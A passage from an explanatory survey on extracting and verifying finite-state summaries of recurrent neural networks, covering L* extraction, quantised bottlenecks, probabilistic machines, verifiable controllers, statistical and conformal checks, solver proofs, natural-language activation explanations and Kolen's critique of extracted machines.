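To split a region, the researchers fit a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary around one hidden state and those near it. Each of these splits adds exactly one region. The first split is coarser and cuts along up to ten units at once, because with very few regions the method can accept a state machine that is much too simple.

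This design guarantees that every counterexample is a real error in the proposed machine. Every state in the final machine is also there because of some actual input, whereas a bad grid can add states that the network doesn't need. The final machine may still differ from the network, since the machine and the partition could both be wrong in the same way.

The Tomita grammars are seven simple sets of strings of 0s and 1s, one of which contains all strings without 000. The method recovered the correct machine from each network trained on these grammars in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on larger, randomly generated machines and gave each extraction 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method reached equivalence on exactly the language the network was trained to recognise. In one case it stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

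The search for counterexamples was as useful as the extracted machines. For a network trained on balanced parentheses, random sampling found so few counterexamples that the extracted machine handled only two levels of nesting. The refinement method produced a machine that handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

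Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. But it couldn't extract a useful machine in 400 seconds. The last complete machine it proposed had 134 states and classified the training strings little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could have represented what the network had learned. L* does not tolerate noise, and it builds ever larger machines for networks that behave irregularly.

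### Quantised bottlenecks

An agent that plays a video game receives images instead of symbols, so L* has no alphabet from which to build its questions. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made both the observations and the memory discrete by changing the network itself:

1. Run the trained agent and record its hidden states and the features that it computes from each image.
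2. Train two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each compresses its input to a short code, rounds every number in the code to −1, 0 or +1, and reconstructs the input from the rounded code.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that the memory and the features have to pass through these "quantised bottlenecks" at every step.
4. If the agent now plays worse, fine-tune the new network to reproduce the original's probabilities for each action.
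5. Run the new network and tabulate every code that occurs, the transitions between codes and the action chosen in each. This table is a Moore machine.
6. Merge equivalent states, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

Rounding normally prevents training, because a small change in the input usually doesn't change the output. Koul and colleagues use the standard workaround of ignoring the rounding when they compute how to adjust the weights.

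A bottleneck of 64 three-valued numbers allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, far more than any grid-based method could explore, but only the codes that occur become states. Inserting the bottleneck also tests the partition. If the agent still plays well when only the code passes from step to step, the code holds enough information for that level of play. However, fine-tuning changes the network, so strictly speaking the machine describes the fine-tuned agent, not the original.

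The first tests used tasks with known solutions, in which an agent has to name which of four hidden modes is current at every step. In "Amnesia" the current observation is enough, in "Blind" the observations are useless and the agent has to count steps, and in "Tracker" it needs both the observations and the step count. For Amnesia, the machines had 6 or 7 states before merging and 4 afterwards. For Tracker, three of the four bottleneck settings gave 23 to 91 states before merging and 10 afterwards, with perfect scores. The fourth gave 58 states before merging and 50 afterwards, with a score of 98%. In every other case, the merged machines matched the known solutions.

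Results on the Tomita grammars show a similar effect. For the grammar that requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, a bottleneck of 16 units gave 316 states, which merged into the correct 4. A bottleneck of 8 units gave only 192 states, but these merged into 115, and the machine was 96% accurate. A code that is too short can therefore produce a larger machine, because it can give the same code to hidden states that should be separate, and the resulting errors produce irregular transitions that merging can't remove.

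On six Atari games the correct machines were unknown. The ranges below cover four bottleneck settings for each game:

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
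| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Four machines matched or nearly matched the original agent's score, while the Breakout machines scored about half as much. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the machine never does. A summary made this way is therefore least reliable in situations that are rare in the recordings. Equal scores are also weaker evidence than high fidelity, because two agents can reach the same score with different actions.

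The machines did reveal things that are hard to see by watching the games. The one-state Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so its actions don't depend on the screen, and it plays a fixed sequence that ends in a loop. In the three-state Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was. Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong agent reacts to the current image and doesn't use its memory.

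### When merging hides the decisions

Merging preserves a machine's actions but not necessarily the meanings of its states. In the maze, the fourth state covers both an agent that hasn't reached the junction and one that has passed it. This doesn't affect predictions of the next action, but no sensible name fits the state.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied seven Atari games and three control tasks. In the merged machines for Pong and Bowling, frames from clearly different moments in the game led to the same state. The researchers had tried to work out what each state did and largely failed, so they went back to the unmerged machines and simplified them in three steps.

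First, they shorten the diagram without changing what the machine does. A chain of states with only one way forward becomes a single arrow, several arrows between the same two states become one, and a loop that the agent always leaves after the same number of rounds becomes part of the chain. The remaining states are decision points, where different observations lead to different next states.

The second step is to identify which part of the image matters at a decision point. The researchers take two observations that lead to different branches and divide the difference between their codes among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the whole difference. The pixels with the largest shares show what separates the two branches.

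Finally, they test whether the decision matters. They remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the agent down the most common branch instead. If the agent's score stays within a set tolerance, they leave the branch out. Unlike the first step, this "functional pruning" changes the agent's behaviour, so the pruned machine shows the decisions the agent needs to maintain its score and leaves out others that the original agent makes.

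For Pong, the first step left a diagram with a single decision point, which the agent reaches once per round. The two images that led to different branches were nearly identical. They differed slightly in the ball's position, because the ball starts in a minutely different place in odd and even rounds. Removing all but one branch didn't affect the score. The same happened in all seven games, where every decision point could go and a fixed sequence of actions remained. Results for five tasks, each with the larger of two bottleneck sizes, show how different the control tasks were:

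| Task | States: unmerged / pruned / merged | Decision points: unmerged / pruned | Score: unmerged / pruned / merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 / 546 / 4 | 5 / 0 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 / 1,832 / 11 | 35 / 0 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
| CartPole | 8 / 4 / 3 | 7 / 2 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 42 / 4 / 3 | 79 / 2 | −77.1 / −79.9 / −86 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 / 1,321 / 19 | 249 / 230 | 204.9 / 197.3 / 147 |

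In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the two remaining decision points make sense. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle call for left again. Lunar Lander kept nearly all its decision points, so its observations matter, but a machine with 1,321 states is too large to serve as a summary. The merged version is small but scores 147 instead of 204.9, even though merging is supposed to preserve behaviour. One likely reason is that the recorded table has gaps, as the maze table did. Merging fills them with guesses, and random variation in the landings then causes the machine to use those guesses.

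The two accounts of Pong seem to contradict each other. Koul and colleagues describe an agent that uses only the screen, while Danesh and colleagues find that it doesn't need the screen. Both can fit the recordings because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, the screen image and the elapsed time can each be worked out from the other, so a table of transitions can't show which one the network uses. Varying the start of the game could show this, but Danesh and colleagues report that their approach sometimes fails in less predictable environments. In randomised Atari games, different episodes went through mostly different states. They suggest that either the method is inadequate or the networks store many separate action sequences and pick the one that best matches the current situation.

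Lu and Liu (2019), in *A2*, had a similar problem with a simulated underwater platform that has to hold its position against currents stronger than its thrusters. Their merged machine was still too large to interpret because each pattern of currents added its own states, so they kept only the states that the agent visited under many different patterns. In about 70% of test episodes, the agent cycled among some of these states, pushing as hard as it could in each. The remaining states describe a strategy common to many conditions, but they omit whatever the agent does in only a few.

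### Machines with probabilities

Even with a good partition, the same region can be followed by different regions. If m fades in 3 out of 100 corridors, a deterministic machine has to either ignore those three or add states for them. A probabilistic machine can instead give the transition to "memory lost" a probability of 0.03.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, extract such machines from text classifiers. They cluster the hidden states with k-means and turn each text into a sequence of cluster numbers that ends with the network's label. They then arrange the sequences in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a path, and count how many pass through each point. If 80 sequences begin with a, of which 50 continue with a and 30 with b, the two branches get probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.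 The algorithm merges points whose paths end in the same symbol and whose continuations are statistically similar. The program starts with two clusters and adds more until it reaches a fidelity target set by the user or runs out of time.

In one example with two clusters, a short film review produced the cluster sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. This sequence led to a state from which the machine reached "positive" with probability 0.85. The network had also classified the review as positive.

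The researchers compared their machines with deterministic ones that keep only the most frequent transition from each cluster. On two collections of film reviews, their machines had an average fidelity of 89% and 96%, compared with 64% and 62% for the deterministic ones. L* did about 3 percentage points better on artificial languages, but it failed to finish on the film reviews. L* treats each word as a separate symbol, and one of the collections has a vocabulary of 20,995 words.

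These percentages overstate how much the machine explains. The machine's input is the sequence of clusters of the network's hidden states, not the review. The network computes its label from the last hidden state. It has already done most of the processing by the time it reaches that state, so the last cluster alone may indicate the answer. Dong and colleagues say the machine is meant to help interpret the network, not to make predictions. They tested only classifiers, whereas an agent's actions affect its later inputs. A small error in a machine that controls an agent can therefore lead the agent into situations the network never encountered.

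### Controllers that can be verified

The extraction methods described so far date from 1996 to 2021. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues extract a machine for a different purpose, to prove how well it will perform. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an environment whose true state the agent can't see directly. The maze is an example, because the view along the corridor doesn't reveal which cue the agent has passed.

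Lexpop first trains a recurrent network by trial and error in a simulation of the environment. It then extracts a finite-state controller with memory nodes and two rules. One rule gives the probability of each action for the current node and observation, and the other gives the probability of each next node. Because the action depends on the observation as well as the node, the controller can be smaller than a Moore machine. The maze needs only two nodes, "left cue seen" and "no left cue seen", instead of four states.

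Finally, Lexpop combines the controller with the model of the environment. If δ is the action rule, η the memory rule and T the environment's transition probabilities, the probability of moving from environment state s and node n to s′ and n′ is

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σ_a δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

This describes a finite system with no choices left, so a program called a model checker can calculate its expected reward or its chance of reaching a goal. A recurrent network's memory is continuous, so researchers can usually only estimate these values for the network itself from simulated runs.

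Lexpop can extract the controller in two ways. One is Alergia, from the same family of tree-merging algorithms that Dong and colleagues used. The other trains a second network whose memory is always one of a fixed number of nodes. This replaces Koul and colleagues' bottleneck, in which the number of possible codes grows exponentially with code length. Moves between nodes can be random, and training uses a smooth approximation of a random choice that gradually becomes sharper. Both methods learn from the observations and actions in over a million recorded steps and do not use the hidden states. In this respect they are closer to methods that build machines from action logs than to the partitions described above.

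Hudák and colleagues tested Lexpop on seven planning problems and compared it with SAYNT, a leading planner that searches for controllers without a neural network. The first four rows of the table give expected rewards, which are negative where the task is to minimize costs, and the last three give the probability of reaching the goal. Higher values are better in every row. Lexpop's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

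| Problem | Environment states | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Controller from Alergia | Controller from second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
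| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The second network's controllers have only three memory nodes but perform almost as well as the original network. The largest drop in the chance of reaching a goal is from 0.61 to 0.58. The controllers beat the planner SAYNT on the five larger problems, but not on rocks-16, where the original network was already much worse than SAYNT. The extraction may not account for all of the difference between network and controller, because the researchers removed illegal actions from the network's choices before recording the data for the controllers.

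The verified values apply to the controller, not the network. If an engineer replaces the network with the controller, the guarantee holds to the extent that the model of the environment is accurate. It doesn't hold if the engineer keeps running the network and uses the controller as a summary, because the network may act differently in a situation that the recordings missed. Similar values don't rule this out, for the same reason that similar Atari scores didn't.

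The losses grow when one controller has to work in many environments. In a second set of tests, each problem was a family of 140 to 12,000 related environments, and a controller's value was its worst result in any of them. Lexpop repeatedly trains the network, extracts a controller, finds the environment where that controller does worst and adds that environment to the training. On the two smallest problems, Lexpop did worse than RFPG, an existing planner for such families. It did far better on the largest, a field of moving obstacles, with average values of −87 for controllers from the second network and −159 for those from Alergia, against −2,114 for RFPG. But the comparison is uneven, because RFPG was so slow there that the researchers had to limit it to controllers without memory.

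On this problem there was also a clear gap between the network's performance in its training environments and the controller's worst case. On another problem, where the agent must avoid obstacles, the gap widened as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of the second network with ordinary continuous memory on the same data. This version performed as well as the original, so the training data were adequate and the loss came from restricting the memory to a few nodes.

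## What makes a summary checkable

The rule "the maze agent turns left in the same step that j goes high" is true when the threshold for j is 0.6. It is false when the threshold is 0.5, because j then goes high at step 9 instead of step 10.

One repair is to allow a short delay. "If j rises while m is high, the agent turns left within one step" becomes

G((¬J ∧ X(J ∧ M)) → X(L ∨ X L))

and is true with either cut. The original rule holds for any cut on j between 0.55 and 0.88, while the repaired one holds for any cut between 0.20 and 0.88, so it depends much less on the observer's choice.

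A looser rule is also easier to satisfy by luck. Suppose j's edge is at step 9 and the agent turns left at one of the 12 steps, chosen at random. The rule would be true 1 time in 12 with no delay allowed, 2 in 12 with a delay of up to one step, and 4 in 12 with a delay of up to three. With no limit on the delay, only the claim about the turn's direction would remain.

The repair is legitimate if there is a reason for it besides the failure. Here there is, because j climbs over several steps, so its edge was never precise to a single step. The researcher should then test the repaired rule on runs that weren't used to repair it. Trying cuts and delays until some combination passes makes a false pass much more likely. Five cuts and four delays give 20 versions of the rule. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing a test it should fail, at least one would pass 64% of the time.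 Versions of one rule tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

### Five checks

Once a researcher has settled on the cuts and the wording, there are five ways to check a rule, roughly in order of strength:

| Check | What passing it establishes |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on the recorded trace | The rule is true of this run, with these cuts |
| Prediction on unseen runs | The rule describes more than the runs it came from |
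| Statistical bound | The error rate is probably below a stated figure, for runs of the same kind |
| Intervention | The network uses what the rule names |
| Proof | No counterexample exists among the cases that the proof covers |

The order is rough because interventions test faithfulness, while the other checks usually test fidelity. Even a proof that a state machine always chooses the same action as the network would not show that the network stores the cue in m.

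Evaluating a rule on the recorded trace takes little compute and catches simple mistakes, such as an edge that is one step off. But j rises only once in the maze run, so the trace tests the rule only once.

When a summary is tested by predicting unseen runs, the cuts, the delay and the rule must not change once those runs begin. The result also needs a baseline that ignores the activations. If nine out of ten new runs have a left cue and the agent follows its cues, "the agent always turns left" is right 90% of the time. A score of 92% for the rule about m and j would then be unimpressive, but it would be good if left and right cues were equally common.

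### What 300 runs can establish

Suppose a rule predicts the turn correctly in all of n new runs. If its true error rate is p, it passes each run with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent runs with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A rule that is wrong in at least 1% of runs would survive 300 runs less than 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. In this sense, 300 runs without a counterexample give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For n runs without a counterexample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

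Showing that a rule's error rate is below 0.1% takes almost 3,000 runs without a counterexample, compared with 300 for 1%. If one counterexample turns up, the 1% bound takes about 470 runs. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a rule on the same runs and keeps the one that passes needs about 600 runs for that bound, because each version can be allowed only a twentieth of the 5% chance of passing wrongly. In the 200 invented runs where the rule failed six times, the observed error rate is 3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 6%.

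The calculation counts runs, not steps, because successive activations aren't independent. Runs in which the rule's condition never occurs don't count either.

The bound also applies only to runs drawn the same way as the test runs. Suppose the rule always fails in very long corridors, where m fades, and nowhere else. If 0.5% of runs drawn this way have such corridors, the rule's error rate is 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 test runs has one. The 1% bound is then correct. But if the agent moves to a building where 30% of runs have such corridors, the error rate becomes 30%. More test runs from the old mazes would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to the new building.

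### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee by widening a prediction into a range that is right as often as the user requires. In the version used in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a researcher sets some runs aside for calibration and measures the error |y − f(x)| of a predictor f on each of them. A high quantile q of these errors then gives the range f(x) ± q for a new run. This range contains the true value y with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of misses the user accepts.

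In the maze, f might predict the step at which the agent will turn. Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the 95th smallest error is 2 steps. If f predicts a turn at step 10 in a new run, the range is steps 8 to 12, and ranges built this way contain the actual turn at least 95% of the time. If nothing sets the new run apart from the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The errors don't need to follow a bell curve, and the guarantee holds even if f predicts poorly, though the ranges will then be wide.

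The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally probable. Independent runs from one source are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a change of building are not, nor are successive steps of one run. The guarantee is also an average over runs. With equal numbers of left and right cues, the ranges could be correct 95% of the time overall, but 100% after a left cue and 90% after a right one.

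The method extends to temporal logic through robustness, a number that is positive when a statement is true. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes a monitor that forecasts the rest of a run and computes a formula's robustness on the forecast. The error on each calibration run is the forecast robustness minus the true robustness. For example, if the forecast robustness of "within 7 steps after the cue, j exceeds 0.6" is 0.28 at step 6 and the 95% quantile of the errors is 0.20, the true robustness is at least 0.08 with 95% probability, so the monitor can report that the statement will hold. If the quantile is 0.35, the lower bound is -0.07, so the monitor can't report that.

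Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, note that real applications often violate exchangeability. They weight each calibration run by how much more likely it is in the new conditions than in the old ones, and estimate this ratio from a limited set of new runs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* instead assumes a limit on how far the two distributions differ and enlarges the quantile accordingly. Both methods require some knowledge of the change. Weighting also can't help if every new corridor is longer than any in the calibration set, because there is no old run to give more weight to.

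### When the summary has to act

A summary can pass these tests while the network chooses every move and the summary only has to predict the next one. If the summary has to forecast a whole run, or replace the network as a controller, its mistakes change the situations it faces next. A summary that matches 99% of the network's moves, with independent errors, matches every move in a 12-step run 89% of the time, but in a 200-step run only 13% of the time.

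Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, trained a deep network to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. They recorded states from the training and searched for short formulas that give the same action as the network in each state. They measured performance by return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is at best 0 for this task. The network averaged −149, but a formula fitted only to the recorded states averaged −1,061. Part of the gap may come from the formula's simplicity, since a short expression can't match the network exactly even on the recorded states.

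Cyranka and colleagues then adjusted the numbers in their formulas to improve the return directly, which brought the averages up to −165 and −207. A formula from earlier work reached −150, practically the same as the network. To see whether the similarity would last, they changed the numerical method that the simulator uses to compute the next state, while keeping the pendulum and the time step the same:

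| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, other numerical method |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |
| Formula with adjusted numbers, better version | −165 | −659 |

The formulas also failed in ways that their average scores didn't show. A search for bad starting positions in the training simulator found a 1,000-step episode in which one formula scored −9,870, while the worst score it found for the deep network was −426. The researchers proved that under the formula that averaged −207, the pendulum can repeat the same motion forever without settling upright, even in the training simulator.

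The deep network also had very bad runs on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, when the researchers halved the time step. But the network and the formulas failed in different cases, so the formulas did not fully describe the network, even though agreement on recorded states and a similar average return would both have suggested that they did so adequately. A better check is to let the summary control the agent, compare whole runs, and search for bad cases as well as averaging over random ones.

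### Interventions

None of this tests whether the network uses the units that a rule names. To test that, a researcher has to change the units' activations, and the rule should predict the outcome in both directions. Holding m at a low value from step 4 onwards should produce a right turn after a left cue, and holding m at 0.8 should produce a left turn after a right cue. The second result is stronger evidence, because damage to the network might also stop it from turning left but is unlikely to make it turn left after a right cue.

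A control is also needed to check that changing another unit by the same amount does not affect the turn. The new values of m should come from real runs, because a value that never occurs in normal operation can put the network into states the rule does not cover.

One successful intervention shows that m can affect the turn in one run. To claim that it usually does, the researcher has to repeat the experiment. By the same calculation as for the 300 runs, 300 interventions that all go as predicted put the failure rate below 1% for interventions of that kind. They don't show that m is the only unit involved. Unit n might carry a second copy of the cue, which affects the turn when m holds an intermediate value.

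### How far proof can go

A proof would show that no counterexample exists, rather than that none appeared in 300 runs. Such a proof is easy to get for two state machines. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) notes that a program can check the equivalence of two deterministic machines in time that grows only polynomially with their size. The problem becomes far harder when a recurrent network replaces one of the machines.

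Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study recurrent networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks assign a weight to every string of symbols, much as a language model assigns probabilities. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic state machine, whether the two agree on all strings.

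The proof builds on an older result that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output so that the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ as long as the unit is 0. A machine with a single state always gives the string that weight, so the two are equivalent only if the program never stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide whether the network and the machine are equivalent in every case. No algorithm can always compute a distance between them either, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent.

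The construction stores a program's whole memory in the digits of a few numbers, which may need unlimited precision. Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many states, so a program could in principle check all of them. But 50 units with 16 bits each have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states. Restricting the comparison to strings up to a maximum length doesn't make it easy:

- For networks with ReLU units and unlimited precision, deciding exact agreement is EXP-hard, meaning that the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the problem's description. Part of the difficulty is that the description can be short even when the strings are long, as a limit of a billion symbols takes only ten digits to write.
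- For networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution, deciding whether the probabilities of any string differ by more than a given amount is NP-hard. This remains true when two bits are enough for every unit and weight.

With no limit on length, an algorithm can answer that last question for proper probability distributions. It lists strings until they account for nearly all the probability under both the network and the machine. The two probabilities of any remaining string are then too small to differ by the required amount. The list may be extremely long.

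These are worst-case results, so a proof may still be possible for a particular network. The undecidability result also covers only ReLU units, and Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether it holds for the squashing functions that many recurrent networks use. Still, the results explain why the L* method of Weiss and colleagues could only approximate its equivalence queries.

### Proofs by solver

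Narrower claims are within reach. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove statements of the form "every input that meets this condition gets this classification". One of their examples has three inputs and two hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network chooses class 1 if u₁ ≥ 4u₂. For the input (1, 1, 3), u₁ is 5 and u₂ is 0, so the network chooses class 1. The same is true of every input that makes u₁ positive and u₂ zero, so the explanation "u₁ is active and u₂ is inactive" is a provably correct summary in terms of activation levels. In terms of the inputs, the same condition is 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. It doesn't cover every input in class 1, because u₁ can also be at least 4u₂ when u₂ is positive.

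For larger networks, the researchers write the network as a logical formula, add a particular input and the claim that the network does not choose its actual class, and give the result to a solver. The solver proves that the combination is contradictory, and a second procedure extracts from the proof a more general condition on the input. Each hidden neuron can be active or inactive, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this number by fixing some or all neurons in the state they have for the given input, then adding those states to the explanation as conditions so that it remains true of the original network.

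The experiments used networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and up to 8 for medical data, and each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. An earlier method never finished on networks deeper than four layers, while the new one handled much deeper ones. With 200 neurons per layer, more attempts ran out of time. The explanations can also be up to hundreds of megabytes each. At that size they are checkable but not useful as summaries, and people need a visualisation or some other simplification to make sense of them.

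All the tested networks were feedforward classifiers, which have no memory. A recurrent network that runs for exactly 12 steps can be rewritten as a feedforward network with 12 layers, so the 50-unit maze agent would be about the right size for a proof. But the proof would cover only 12-step runs, and proving a claim about the agent's behaviour would also require a formula for the maze.

In a second experiment, Kolárik and colleagues use a method that could help remove the restriction to a fixed length. They treat the layers as steps in time and search for an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true from each step to the next, and guarantees the right outcome at the end. Suppose that in a simplified maze agent the cue sets m to 0.7, each corridor step changes m to 0.9m + 0.07, and the agent turns left at the junction if m is at least 0.6. The property "m ≥ 0.6"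 is true after the cue. If it is true at one step, m is at least 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.07 = 0.61 at the next. The agent will therefore turn left after a corridor of any length. Test runs could not establish this, however many there were. If each step changed m to 0.95m instead, the property would fail, because 0.6 would become 0.57.

The search program was a proof of concept. It worked on some medical networks, mainly when the researchers fixed the neurons' states, but ran out of time on every image task. They also had to supply templates for the properties it tried. The formulas in their proofs use exact real numbers, so the proofs don't account for the rounding that computers do.

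Rounding matters less for the proofs by Cyranka and colleagues because they used interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain the true value. The ranges widen as calculations accumulate, and for the deep cart-pole network, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, they became too wide to prove how bad its worst long runs were. The researchers could still prove that some of its motions repeat forever. A single proven counterexample is enough to refute a summary, so it is often more practical to prove where a summary fails than to prove that it never does.

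### Prose tested by reconstruction

Some descriptions of activations are in ordinary English and come with a numerical test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method of this kind that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from this text alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

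A good score shows that the text contains enough information to narrow down the vector, but not that its sentences are true. Suppose a verbalizer described every high-m state of the maze agent as "the agent is afraid of the dark". A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to turn this phrase into a high m, and the score would be as good as for "the agent remembers a left cue".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a private code that extreme. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning. But the texts contained many false claims about what the model had read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage didn't mention. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference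 was so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak test of any single claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training. But when *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the recipe on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the score can distinguish a true description of an activation from false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, across 40 conversations. But it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes false claims whose wording the reconstruction depends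 on. A drop in the score after someone changes a claim therefore doesn't prove that the claim was true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a text is sufficient to recover the activation, while an intervention bears directly on faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme, but not the text's other sentences, some of which described earlier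 lines that didn't exist.

Prose of this kind can still lead to checkable statements. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such conversations, the researchers counted how often the texts mentioned each language at each point, which turned the prose back into a trace. Mentions of the language the model would switch to became frequent well before its first word in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Further conversations could contradict this temporal pattern. The pattern also led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

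## Are the symbols in the network or in the observer's choices?

All of these checks start from symbols that somebody has chosen. Two researchers could divide an agent's hidden states in different ways, extract different state machines, and each find that their machine predicts the agent well. It would then be unclear whether either machine describes the network or only reflects how the researcher divided its states. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extracted machines can be illusions of this kind, and researchers still debate a newer version of the problem.

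### Kolen's argument

Kolen was responding to early extraction methods that clustered a recurrent network's hidden states. His argument has four steps:

1. A network's hidden state is a list of real numbers, which can vary continuously.
2. A finite set of states appears only when an observer divides those values into regions.
3. Different divisions can give different machines, and even machines of different kinds.
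4. The extracted machine therefore describes the observation as much as the network.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, apart from the fact that computers round their numbers. Kolen supports the third with two demonstrations.

The first is a network of three units with no input. It outputs A if its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first lay on both sides of the output boundary after seven iterations, and after fifty they had spread over the network's full range. Like the tent map, this network is chaotic.

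An observer who counts all 1,000 points as one state would see that state lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, although nothing in the network is random. Smaller regions only delay the problem. If distances double at every step, regions a thousand times narrower give about ten more predictable steps. According to Kolen, the mistake is to cluster points by distance, when by definition two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input.

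The second demonstration, in Kolen and Pollack's *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), uses a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between looks, the dot stays on each side for three or four looks. The record then consists of three "sentences": rrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrrllll. Slower wheels give longer runs, but the two runs in a sentence never differ in length by more than one.

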